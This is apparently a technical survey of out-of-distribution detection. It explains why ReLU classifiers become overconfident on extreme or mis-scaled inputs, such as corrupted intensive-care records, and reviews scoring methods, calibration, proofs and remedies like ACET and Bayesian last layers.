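# Extreme activations and overconfidence in out-of-distribution detection

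## How a classifier is used to detect unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. The task matters because an ordinary neural network classifier assigns one of its classes to any input of the right format, even one that belongs to none of them, and its accuracy on familiar data is no guide to its accuracy on other data.

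Many detectors read a classifier's output probabilities, or the values its inner units produce, and treat a weak or unusual response as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. This method fails when an unfamiliar input produces a very strong response. Some units then output values far above those they output on familiar data (extreme activations), the probability of the predicted class approaches 1, and the detector accepts the input as familiar. Some remedies cut off the extreme values before computing the score, while others measure them and count them as evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

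Suppose a network uses data from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Someone misplaces a decimal point, so one patient's blood glucose is recorded at a hundred times its true value, but the rest of the record is ordinary. A doctor would want the system to reject the record, or at least to give an uncertain prediction.

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether models' uncertainty could separate corrupted patient records from the originals. They trained several kinds of model on two American intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, using 588 features per stay. They then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the whole test set, and repeated this with a hundred different features. For most of the models, the separation got worse as the factor grew and ended far below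 chance. Ensembles of networks, a standard way to improve uncertainty estimates, mostly failed in the same way as single networks.

A simple range check on glucose would catch the mis-scaled value in this illustration. Ulmer and colleagues also point out that real changes in a patient population tend to appear as new combinations of values, and seldom as a shift in one value. The example is still useful because the record is clearly abnormal and an experimenter can make it more abnormal at will.

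### From the record to a probability

The record enters the network as a vector x. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies a nonlinear function. This report mainly concerns networks where that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, u), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. ReLU has no upper limit, so an unusually large glucose value can produce unusually large activations in layer after layer.

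The last layer before the class scores, the penultimate layer, outputs the vector h(x). One more linear map turns h(x) into the logits, a raw score for each class:

z = Wh(x) + b

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / ∑ⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The mortality model has two classes, survival and death. (Many two-class networks output a single number and apply a sigmoid function, which is equivalent to a softmax with one logit fixed at zero.) The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and even small differences can produce high probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%.

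### From the network to a novelty score

A post-hoc detector works on an already trained network without changing its weights. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023), a benchmark of detectors on intensive-care data, describes the general form. A function f gives each input x a novelty score, and the detector flags x as OOD if f(x) reaches a threshold. The usual threshold is the value that lets through a high share of familiar inputs, often 95%, so setting it requires only ID data. Many papers give familiar inputs high scores, but here a higher score always means "more likely OOD".

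Three common scores use only the logits. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). It treats an input as more novel when the predicted class has a lower probability. Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over all the classes. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), is computed without the softmax, as the negative log of the sum of the exponentiated logits.

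Suppose the mortality model gives a patient the logits 3 for survival and 1 for death. The exponentials are 20.09 and 2.72, which sum to 22.80. The MSP is 20.09 / 22.80 = 0.881, and the energy is −log 22.80 = −3.127. In the last column of the table, both logits are 5 higher.

| Score | Formula for the novelty score | Logits (3, 1) | Logits (8, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −maxₖ pₖ | −0.881 | −0.881 |
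| Entropy | −∑ₖ pₖ log pₖ | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Energy (EBO) | −log ∑ₖ exp(zₖ) | −3.127 | −8.127 |

Adding 5 to every logit leaves MSP and entropy unchanged but lowers the energy by exactly 5. Liu and colleagues show that the log of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two cancels some of the information that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) gives a familiar photograph an MSP of 1.0 and a picture of a house number an MSP of 0.99. The energies, −11.19 and −7.11, are much easier to tell apart. However, large logits still make an input look familiar under the energy score, so large activations remain a problem.

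Other scores look at the features h(x) themselves. The Mahalanobis score (MDS), from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fits a Gaussian distribution to the training features of each class, with a separate mean μₖ for every class and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. The novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest mean:

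MDS(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

Inverting Σ makes a deviation count for more in directions where familiar features hardly vary. The appendix of *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) omits the inverse, which would make deviations in those directions count for less. This looks like a misprint, since the original formula has the inverse.

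The same appendix describes other feature-based scores. The KNN score is the distance from an input's features to their k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. ViM combines the logits with a measure of the information in the features that is missing from the logits. The Gram score summarises the activations of intermediate layers in Gram matrices (tables of products between activations) and checks whether the entries fall outside their range on the training data.

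No score performs best in every test. Lee and colleagues found that the plain Mahalanobis score was better than MSP at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers. But Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found in *ReAct* that the same score did worse than guessing on two of four OOD sets for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

### What AUC and FPR95 measure

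Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly drawn ID input. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The size of an improvement can differ considerably between FPR95 and AUC. On the CIFAR-10 network of Liu and colleagues, replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, while the average AUC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are, so neither shows what share of a detector's alarms will be false.

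An AUC below 50% means the detector tends to rank genuine records as more novel than corrupted ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a residual network (ResNet, a design with shortcut connections between layers) on eICU and used MSP to score novelty. The AUC was 47.9% when one variable was multiplied by 10, 30.6% with a factor of 100, and 13.2% with a factor of 1,000. At 13.2%, the genuine record looks more novel than the corrupted one in about 87 of 100 random pairs. An uninformative score that rejects 5% of genuine records would also reject 5% of corrupted ones. A detector with its ranking reversed will usually reject fewer, and raising the factor makes a corrupted record less likely to be rejected.

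Reversing the sign of the score would raise 13.2% to 86.8%, but it would worsen detection wherever the score already ranks unfamiliar inputs correctly. On a CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, MSP reached 88.4% against images from other datasets and 0.2% against adversarial images, which an algorithm had altered to increase the network's error. A reversed score would detect the adversarial images but drop to 11.6% on the others, and nobody knows in advance which kind the network will receive.

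### Overconfidence and calibration

Azizmalayeri and colleagues use the maximum softmax probability as the model's confidence, and define overconfidence as confidence in the predicted class that increases as inputs move away from the in-distribution data. The more common meaning, used in work on calibration, is that a model's probabilities are too high for its accuracy.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain calibration with an example: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Their most effective remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before the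 softmax. They fit T on held-out data from the training distribution. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. It reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, from 16.53% to 1.26%.

A model can be well calibrated on familiar data and still assign higher confidence to inputs the further they lie from its training set. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested whether calibration nevertheless helps detection. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of their CIFAR-10 ResNet from 4.47% to 1.28%, but they report that it raised the detection AUC over plain MSP by at most about 1% across all experiments.

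For the two-class patient data the gain has to be zero. With two classes the MSP depends only on the gap between the logits, and dividing every gap by the same T leaves the order of the inputs as it was. The eICU results for the ResNet are indeed identical with and without scaling. With more classes the order can change, and the paper's own image results do not fit the claim. These are the AUCs for its 32-layer ResNet:

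| ID data | OOD inputs | MSP | MSP with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One variable × 10 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 59.7 | 6.0 |
| MNIST | Other datasets | 98.3 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | One variable × 10 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Other datasets | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | One variable × 10 | 29.0 | 34.1 |
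| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Other datasets | 75.0 | 75.5 |

The gains reach 5.1 points, and the largest loss is almost 54. That loss is strange because the MNIST network already had an ECE of only 0.38%. Rounding may explain it. If the probabilities of both digits and adversarial images are so close to 1 that the computer stores them as exactly 1, the inputs tie, which pulls the AUC towards 50%. A temperature above 1 would break the ties and expose the reversed order. The largest logit, which does not saturate in this way, gives an AUC of 2.7% on the same test.

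So "at most 1%" is too strong, but better calibration on familiar data still did not reliably improve detection, and it left the worst rankings as bad as before or made them worse. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) still lists overconfident predictions on OOD data among the obstacles to using deep learning where safety is critical.

### The expectation behind the scores

Using maximum softmax probability (MSP) or entropy to detect unfamiliar inputs relies on the model being less certain about them than about familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel presented this as an observed tendency, and they distinguished between using confidence to rank inputs and treating it as an accurate probability. Their MNIST classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which makes no sense as a probability of being right. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUC of 90%, because the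 digits generally got even higher values.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had published a counterexample two years earlier, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They used an evolutionary algorithm that mutated images at random and kept a new version if the network gave some class a higher probability than it had given that class for any earlier image. On MNIST, every run needed fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

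Networks trained on ImageNet were harder to fool than those trained on MNIST. Mutating pixels independently gave a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. An encoding that favours regular patterns raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Retraining the ImageNet networks with the fooling images as an extra class cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but 15 rounds of retraining did not help on MNIST.

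These images come from a deliberate search for high confidence, so they show that such inputs exist but are little evidence of how often a working system will meet one. The mis-scaled patient record is more worrying because an ordinary mistake is enough to produce it. The explanation that Nguyen and colleagues favoured covers both cases. The boundaries a classifier learns between classes divide up the whole input space, including the vast parts that contain no training data. An input far from every boundary can get a probability near 1 for a class, however little it resembles the examples of that class. Later work proved this for ReLU networks.

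## Why ReLU networks become certain far from their training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input x, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1 as all the entries of x are multiplied by a growing factor α. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with average or max pooling, as long as the activation function is ReLU or leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero). It also holds with batch normalisation, because that is a fixed linear map at prediction time.

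### From layers to linear pieces

Once it is settled which ReLU units are on (those with a positive input) and which are off, each ReLU step amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix Φ, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For a network with two hidden layers, the logits are then

z = W₃Φ₂(W₂Φ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Multiplying out the brackets leaves one matrix and one constant vector:

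z = Vx + a, with V = W₃Φ₂W₂Φ₁W₁ and a = W₃Φ₂W₂Φ₁b₁ + W₃Φ₂b₂ + b₃

A map of this form is called affine. Row k of V, written vₖ, contains each input feature's weight in the logit of class k.

The on/off pattern changes as the input x moves, and V and a change with it. For a given pattern, the input to every unit is an affine function of x, so a flat surface separates the inputs that turn a unit on from those that turn it off. The inputs that share a pattern therefore form a polytope, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. Polytopes are convex, so the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

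### Following a ray outwards

The points αx, for all positive α, form a ray from the origin through x. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

On this last stretch V and a no longer change. The gap between the logits of classes k and j is

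zₖ − zⱼ = α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

The second term is constant and the first grows in proportion to α. Let k be the class with the largest value of vₖ·x. Its lead over every other class grows without limit, so every exponential in

pₖ = 1 / (1 + ∑ⱼ≠ₖ exp(−(zₖ − zⱼ)))

tends to zero, and pₖ tends to 1.

Suppose a network has two classes and one feature, which starts at 1. In the outermost region, the logits rise by 0.8 and 0.3 per unit of the feature, and both intercepts are zero.

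| α | Logits | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 8 and 3 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 80 and 30 | 50 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² |

In double precision, a computer stores the last value as exactly 1. Nothing in the training data supports this certainty. Training set the two slopes where there was data, and the network extends them to any distance.

This network needs a logit gap of about 6.9 for 99.9% confidence, which it reaches at α = 14. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would halve every gap, but the network would still reach 99.9% confidence at α = 28. Hein and colleagues conclude that no rescaling of the softmax can detect inputs far from the training data.

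Confidence can fall along part of the ray. If the second class had an intercept of 2, the network would assign it 82% confidence at α = 1, assign each class 50% at α = 4, and assign the first class 95% at α = 10. The theorem applies only once α is large enough, and it doesn't specify how large that is.

### The conditions of the theorem

Hein and colleagues assume that V has no two identical rows in any region. If two leading classes had the same row, the gap between their scores would stay at aₖ − aⱼ however far the input moved, and the network would not become certain of either. They find identical rows hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant in that region. The output can be constant, because V is zero if every unit in some layer is off. The assumption is stronger than the proof needs, since identical rows don't affect the result if they belong to classes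 whose scores fall behind the leading one.

Two classes with different rows can still tie along a particular ray if (vₖ − vⱼ)·x is zero. These inputs lie on a finite number of flat surfaces, which have no volume, so the theorem holds for "almost any" input. The argument also depends on activations that can grow without limit (see "Where extreme activations come from").

### Scaling a single feature

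In the patient record with the misplaced decimal point, one value out of 588 is a hundred times too large and the rest are normal. Multiplying only that value moves the record along a line parallel to one axis, and not along a ray from the origin. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the proof to this case. The convexity argument works for any straight line, so the record again ends up in one region for good. If d is the scaled feature, the gap there is

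zₖ − zⱼ = α(vₖd − vⱼd)x_d + constant

where vₖd is the entry of V for class k and feature d, and the constant collects the intercepts and all the other features.

Ulmer and Cinà prove that one class becomes certain if V has no zero entries and column d has no duplicates. These conditions are again stronger than necessary, because it is enough that one class has the largest value of vₖd x_d. If glucose had no influence on the survival logit, that entry of V would be zero, but a positive entry for death would still widen the gap between the two logits as glucose increased.

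When the glucose value is large enough, the rest of the patient's record no longer affects the predicted class. A ReLU network's output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, so ordinary differences between patients in the other 587 features shift the logits by a limited amount. The effect of glucose has no such limit, and at extreme values each logit must change with glucose at the same rate for every patient. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, every patient whose glucose reading is inflated enough gets the same prediction, with confidence close to 1.

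The theorem has several exceptions:

- **The network may not use the feature in the outermost region.** All its entries are then zero, and scaling it changes nothing. In a test on synthetic data, Ulmer and Cinà found at least one zero entry in V for about 6.3% of the plotted points, all of them in a single outer region.
- **A decision boundary may run parallel to the scaled axis.** Moving along the boundary leaves the gap between the two classes unchanged. With two logits this means equal entries in column d, and with a single sigmoid output it means a zero entry.
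- **The value may be zero to begin with.** Multiplying it then has no effect. In standardised data, zero is the value of an average patient.
- **The feature may be categorical.** A field for sex or ward type has a few permitted codes, so no limit exists to reason about. Ulmer and Cinà leave this case open.

### Fixed values and certainty in ensembles

An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off a random selection of its units each time. Both methods average the resulting probabilities and make it possible to measure how much the predictions differ.

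Ulmer and Cinà consider four scores for such a group. MSP and entropy use the averaged probabilities. Class variance is the variance of each class's probability across the members, averaged over the classes. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, so it is high when each member makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ. Ulmer and Cinà's main theorem is that all four scores converge to fixed values as one feature grows.

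A fixed value is not the same as certainty. Suppose that an ensemble has five members and two classes, and that each member has become certain of one class:

| Members' predictions | MSP | Class variance | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five choose A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three choose A, two choose B | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The theorem allows the limits in both rows. In the first row, every score makes the input look perfectly familiar. In the second, the entropy is close to its two-class maximum of 0.69, so a detector would probably flag the input. A single network's confidence can also converge to a value below 1. For example, if the two leading classes have equal slopes and intercepts of 0.5 and 0, their probabilities converge to 0.62 and 0.38.

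The formal version of the theorem needs a correction. Ulmer and Cinà claim that the gradient of the score tends to zero, so that small changes to any feature eventually stop affecting the score, and they assume only that V has no zero entries. They overlook ties, where two logits grow at the same rate. Suppose the two logits are u + w and u − w, where u is the scaled feature and w is another one. V has no zero entries, but the gap between the logits stays at 2w however large u becomes, so the probabilities still depend on w. The weaker claim, that each score approaches a fixed value as u grows, holds without any such assumption, because each member's logits are eventually affine in α, so its softmax has a limit, and all four scores depend continuously on the members' probabilities.

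Whether an ensemble detects extreme inputs therefore depends on whether its members disagree about them. Ulmer and Cinà illustrate this on a synthetic dataset of two interleaved crescents. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had open-ended regions of constant certainty far from the data. These regions were less apparent for an anchored ensemble, whose training procedure encourages the members to differ. The example is only two-dimensional, but it is consistent with the failure of ordinary ensembles on the intensive-care records. Training several networks on the same data does not guarantee that their slopes will favor different classes.

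### How much scaling it takes

Hein and colleagues generated images of uniform random noise and multiplied each by a factor α, looking for the smallest α at which a trained network's confidence reached 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, so the distance at which a network becomes this confident can be quite short.

However, pixel values are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and most of the scaled images exceeded it, so no camera could have produced them. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a bounded domain. Hein and colleagues therefore repeated the test after clipping the scaled images, which sets every value above 1 to 1. On each of the four datasets they used, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still got a confidence above 95%. But at a scaling factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the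 maximum, so the images look more like white squares than noise.

Networks respond differently to ordinary unfamiliar photographs than to scaled inputs. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on pictures of house numbers, so MSP ranked most pairs correctly, with an AUC of 85.0%. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) discusses a stronger version of this pattern, which Kang and colleagues had found across eight datasets. As inputs became less familiar, the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs tended to drift towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers inputs that are extreme in size, only one way of being out-of-distribution. Unfamiliar photographs stay inside the box and may produce weaker features than familiar ones, and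 many of the networks contain normalisation layers that limit their activations.

Laboratory values, unlike pixels, often have no enforced upper limit, so a data-entry error can move a record along the kind of line that Ulmer and Cinà analysed.

### Smooth activation functions

Many recent networks use smooth alternatives to ReLU. GELU multiplies its input u by Φ(u), the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, and SiLU multiplies it by the sigmoid of u. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU.

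GELU and SiLU approach ReLU for large inputs. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that GELU(λu)/λ and SiLU(λu)/λ tend to ReLU(u) as λ grows. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) likewise groups GELU and SiLU as "ReLU-like", and puts the sigmoid and a rescaled tanh in a separate group of functions that resemble a step function.

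The result about certainty also holds for GELU and SiLU networks. GELU differs from ReLU by at most about 0.17, and SiLU by at most about 0.28. Later layers can magnify these differences only by a fixed factor, so the logits of a GELU or SiLU network stay within a constant distance of those of a ReLU network with the same weights, however extreme the input. If a logit gap in the ReLU network grows without limit, so does the gap in the other network, and the softmax again tends to 1. This holds whether the scaling affects one feature or all of them.

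Measurements by Rocha and colleagues agree with this. They trained small GELU networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, then measured the output far outside that range. In 14 of 15 networks, the output grew linearly in both directions. A single GELU unit flattens on one side, but a network usually has both units with positive input weights, which are active far to the right, and units with negative input weights, which are active far to the left. In the remaining network, all the input weights had become positive, so every unit was off far to the left and the output flattened to a constant there. These networks have one input and a numerical output, so the experiment tests how outputs grow, not how confident a classifier is.

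A sigmoid network in the same study levelled off on both sides. A classifier built from bounded units has bounded logits, so it cannot become arbitrarily certain. It can still be very certain, since a logit gap of 7 is enough for 99.9% confidence.

Layer normalisation has a similar effect on networks with unbounded units. It subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation, which removes their overall size but keeps their relative pattern. Ziomek and colleagues analysed infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared loss. They showed that without layer normalisation the expected output is unbounded for some training sets, and that a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network bounds it for every training set.

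They trained ordinary networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. Layer normalisation raised the share of variance explained on the larger proteins from 31% to about 50%. They also show that the guarantee depends on how training proceeds, because some of the weight settings that minimise the training loss still allow arbitrarily large outputs. As with the sigmoid, a bounded output can still be a confident one. Transformers use layer normalisation throughout, and "Tests on patient records" covers how they behave.

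### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues tried to remove this overconfidence through training. Their simpler method, CEDA, fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises the network for high confidence on them. Half of the noise images have random pixel values and half are training images with shuffled pixels. CEDA blurs them all so that they look less artificial, then restores their contrast.

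A network trained with CEDA can have low confidence on one noise image and still be highly confident on its neighbours. The stronger method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), searches around each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and applies the penalty there. The search takes 40 gradient steps per image.

They tested the networks on noise images altered by a longer search of 200 steps. These are the AUCs for telling such images from familiar ones by MSP:

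| Trained on | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.1 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.4 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 99.8 |

Classification hardly suffered, and on CIFAR-10 the error fell from 8.87% to 8.44%. The benefit for real images depended on how much they resembled the training set. The CIFAR-10 network's AUC rose from 85.0% to 98.1% on house numbers, but on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much more similar to CIFAR-10's, it fell from 85.6% to 85.2%.

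ACET cannot escape the theorem, since the network still consists of affine pieces. The same scaling test makes this visible:

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median α for 99.9% confidence, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median α for 99.9% confidence, ACET | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Above 95% confidence after projection, ordinary training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
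| Above 95% confidence after projection, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

On MNIST the required factor became too large to have practical meaning. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 it rose but remained moderate, and on CIFAR-100 it did not change. Yet after projection, none of the CIFAR-100 images got high confidence. ACET seems to work inside the box, where its noise images lie, but to offer little protection outside it. That may be enough for camera images, but for patient data someone would first have to decide how far the noise should extend.

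### Models that become uncertain with distance

Some classifiers do become uncertain far from their data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points:

zₖ(x) = ∑ₗ cₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Far from every training point all the bumps vanish, all the logits go to zero, and each of the K classes gets a probability of 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if

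r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, all probabilities lie between 9% and 11% once r exceeds 2.64. Hein and colleagues called finding a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added a second component to a ReLU classifier to lower its confidence far from the training data. They fit two densities, each a mixture of 100 Gaussians, one to familiar images and the other to a large collection of miscellaneous images. The final prediction is a weighted average of the classifier's softmax and a uniform distribution over the classes, with weights that depend on which density is higher at the input. If the Gaussians for miscellaneous images are wider than those for familiar ones, their density falls more slowly with distance, so the uniform distribution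 dominates the average far from the data, however confident the ReLU classifier is. The averaging never changes the predicted class.

Meinke and Hein can also guarantee low confidence for every point within a certain distance of a given noise image. When they searched those neighbourhoods for confident predictions, every other detector they tried failed on at least one dataset. Their method needs a density model of the raw inputs, and in their experiments they also trained it on a collection of unfamiliar images.

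The ray argument can also help a detector that uses densities. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how single cells respond to interventions, restates a theorem about NatPN, a model that places a density on the features of a ReLU network. Scaling up an input eventually moves it into a last region, as before, where its features grow without bound. The density at those features tends to zero, so the model's evidence for its prediction shrinks. The theorem requires the rows of the feature map in that region to be linearly independent.

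### A Bayesian last layer

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) keeps the trained network but changes how it computes probabilities. A Bayesian network averages its predictions over a distribution of weights instead of using a single value for each weight. The paper applies this only to the last layer, with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. The spread of the Gaussian comes from the curvature of the training objective, a method known as a Laplace approximation, so weights that the data hardly constrain get a large variance.

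For two classes, a standard approximation replaces the logit gap with

gap = μᵀh(x) / √(1 + (π/8) h(x)ᵀΣh(x))

where μ contains the mean weights and Σ is their covariance. When the features h(x) grow in proportion to α, so does the numerator. The variance under the root grows with α², so the denominator grows in proportion to α as well. The ratio therefore settles at a constant, and Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence far away is at most

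σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ))

where σ is the sigmoid function and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

In the two-class example, the gap grew by 0.5 per unit. Suppose the standard deviation of this slope is also 0.5. The confidence is then 0.62 at α = 1, 0.82 at α = 10 and 0.83 at α = 100, where it levels off. The predicted class stays the same because the denominator is always positive.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on pairs of easily confused classes, with uniform noise images scaled by 100 as the OOD inputs. The AUC rose from 11.3% to 99.5% on a pair from CIFAR-10 and from 0.2% to 99.6% on a pair from MNIST. Average confidence on familiar images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4% on the CIFAR-10 pair. The test favoured the method, because they had tuned the spread of the weights to give low confidence on uniform noise.

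The theorem covers only two classes, and with more classes the method can fail. On full datasets with noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer method reached an AUC of at least 99.6% on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100. On MNIST, it still gave the noise an average confidence of 99.9%, and the AUC was 9.6%. A version that treats the weights of all layers as uncertain raised the MNIST AUC to 97.3%, but it needs more computation.

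A constant below 1 may also be too high to be useful. A follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds a source of variance that is negligible near the data and grows with α³. It corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLU features spread over the whole input space, and adding it requires no retraining. The denominator now grows faster than the numerator, so the gap shrinks towards zero and the confidence approaches 1/K for any number of classes K. The proof relies on approximating the network as linear in its weights and on a similar approximation to the softmax average.

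The guarantee applies to inputs extremely far from the training data, and the gains on ordinary unfamiliar images were uneven. Adding the extra variance to the Bayesian last layer lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD sets from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 69.5% to 65.8% for CIFAR-100. Tuning that variance on noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 averages to 24.2% and 63.0%. A classifier that becomes completely uncertain at a great distance can therefore still accept most unfamiliar photographs.

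## Where extreme activations come from

A mis-scaled patient record produces large activations because the input is large. Photographs can't produce them this way because their pixel values stay within a fixed range. Yet Sun and colleagues found unusually large activations when they gave a network ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things. Remedies that clip extreme activations and remedies that measure them both start from this observation. In other measurements on similar networks, however, unfamiliar images produced smaller features than familiar ones.

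### Activations in an ImageNet network

Sun and colleagues recorded the output of each of the 2,048 units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They showed the network ImageNet photographs and pictures of plants from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, using only plant species that ImageNet lacks.

On ImageNet, the mean and standard deviation of each unit's activation over all the images were nearly the same from one unit to the next. On the plant images, the means varied widely between units and were sharply higher at some, so their distribution had a long upper tail. The distribution was skewed in the same way for two collections of scenes (SUN and Places) and one of textures. Images of pure Gaussian noise also produced overly high activations. The contrast with ImageNet was weaker in earlier layers, which respond to simple features, such as edges,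 that familiar and unfamiliar photographs share.

The narrowness of the OOD collections may explain some of the unevenness in these averages. ImageNet mixes a thousand classes, so a unit that responds to leaves is active on only a few of them, and its mean ends up close to those of other units. The same unit would have a high mean over a collection of plants, even if the pictures came from ImageNet. Sun and colleagues compared the OOD collections with ImageNet as a whole. Comparing them with a narrow slice of ImageNet, such as its dog breeds, would separate the effect of narrowness from the effect of being out of distribution.

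### Normalisation with the wrong statistics

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation causes the pattern. A batch normalisation layer standardises the value u that reaches each unit:

output = scale × (u − m) / s + shift

The network learns the scale and the shift. During training, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of u over the current batch of images. At prediction time the layer uses averages of m and s stored during training, so it standardises out-of-distribution inputs with statistics from the training data.

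Suppose u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on familiar images, but mean 2 and standard deviation 3 on unfamiliar ones, and that the scale is 1 and the shift is 0. An unfamiliar image two standard deviations above the mean for unfamiliar images has u = 8. Normalizing with the stored statistics leaves this value at 8, far outside the familiar range, while normalizing with statistics from the unfamiliar images would reduce it to 2.

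To test the idea, Sun and colleagues re-estimated m and s on a batch of OOD images and used the new values for those images. The unit means became nearly constant, as they are on ImageNet, and the AUC of the energy score rose sharply:

| OOD images | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 99.59 |
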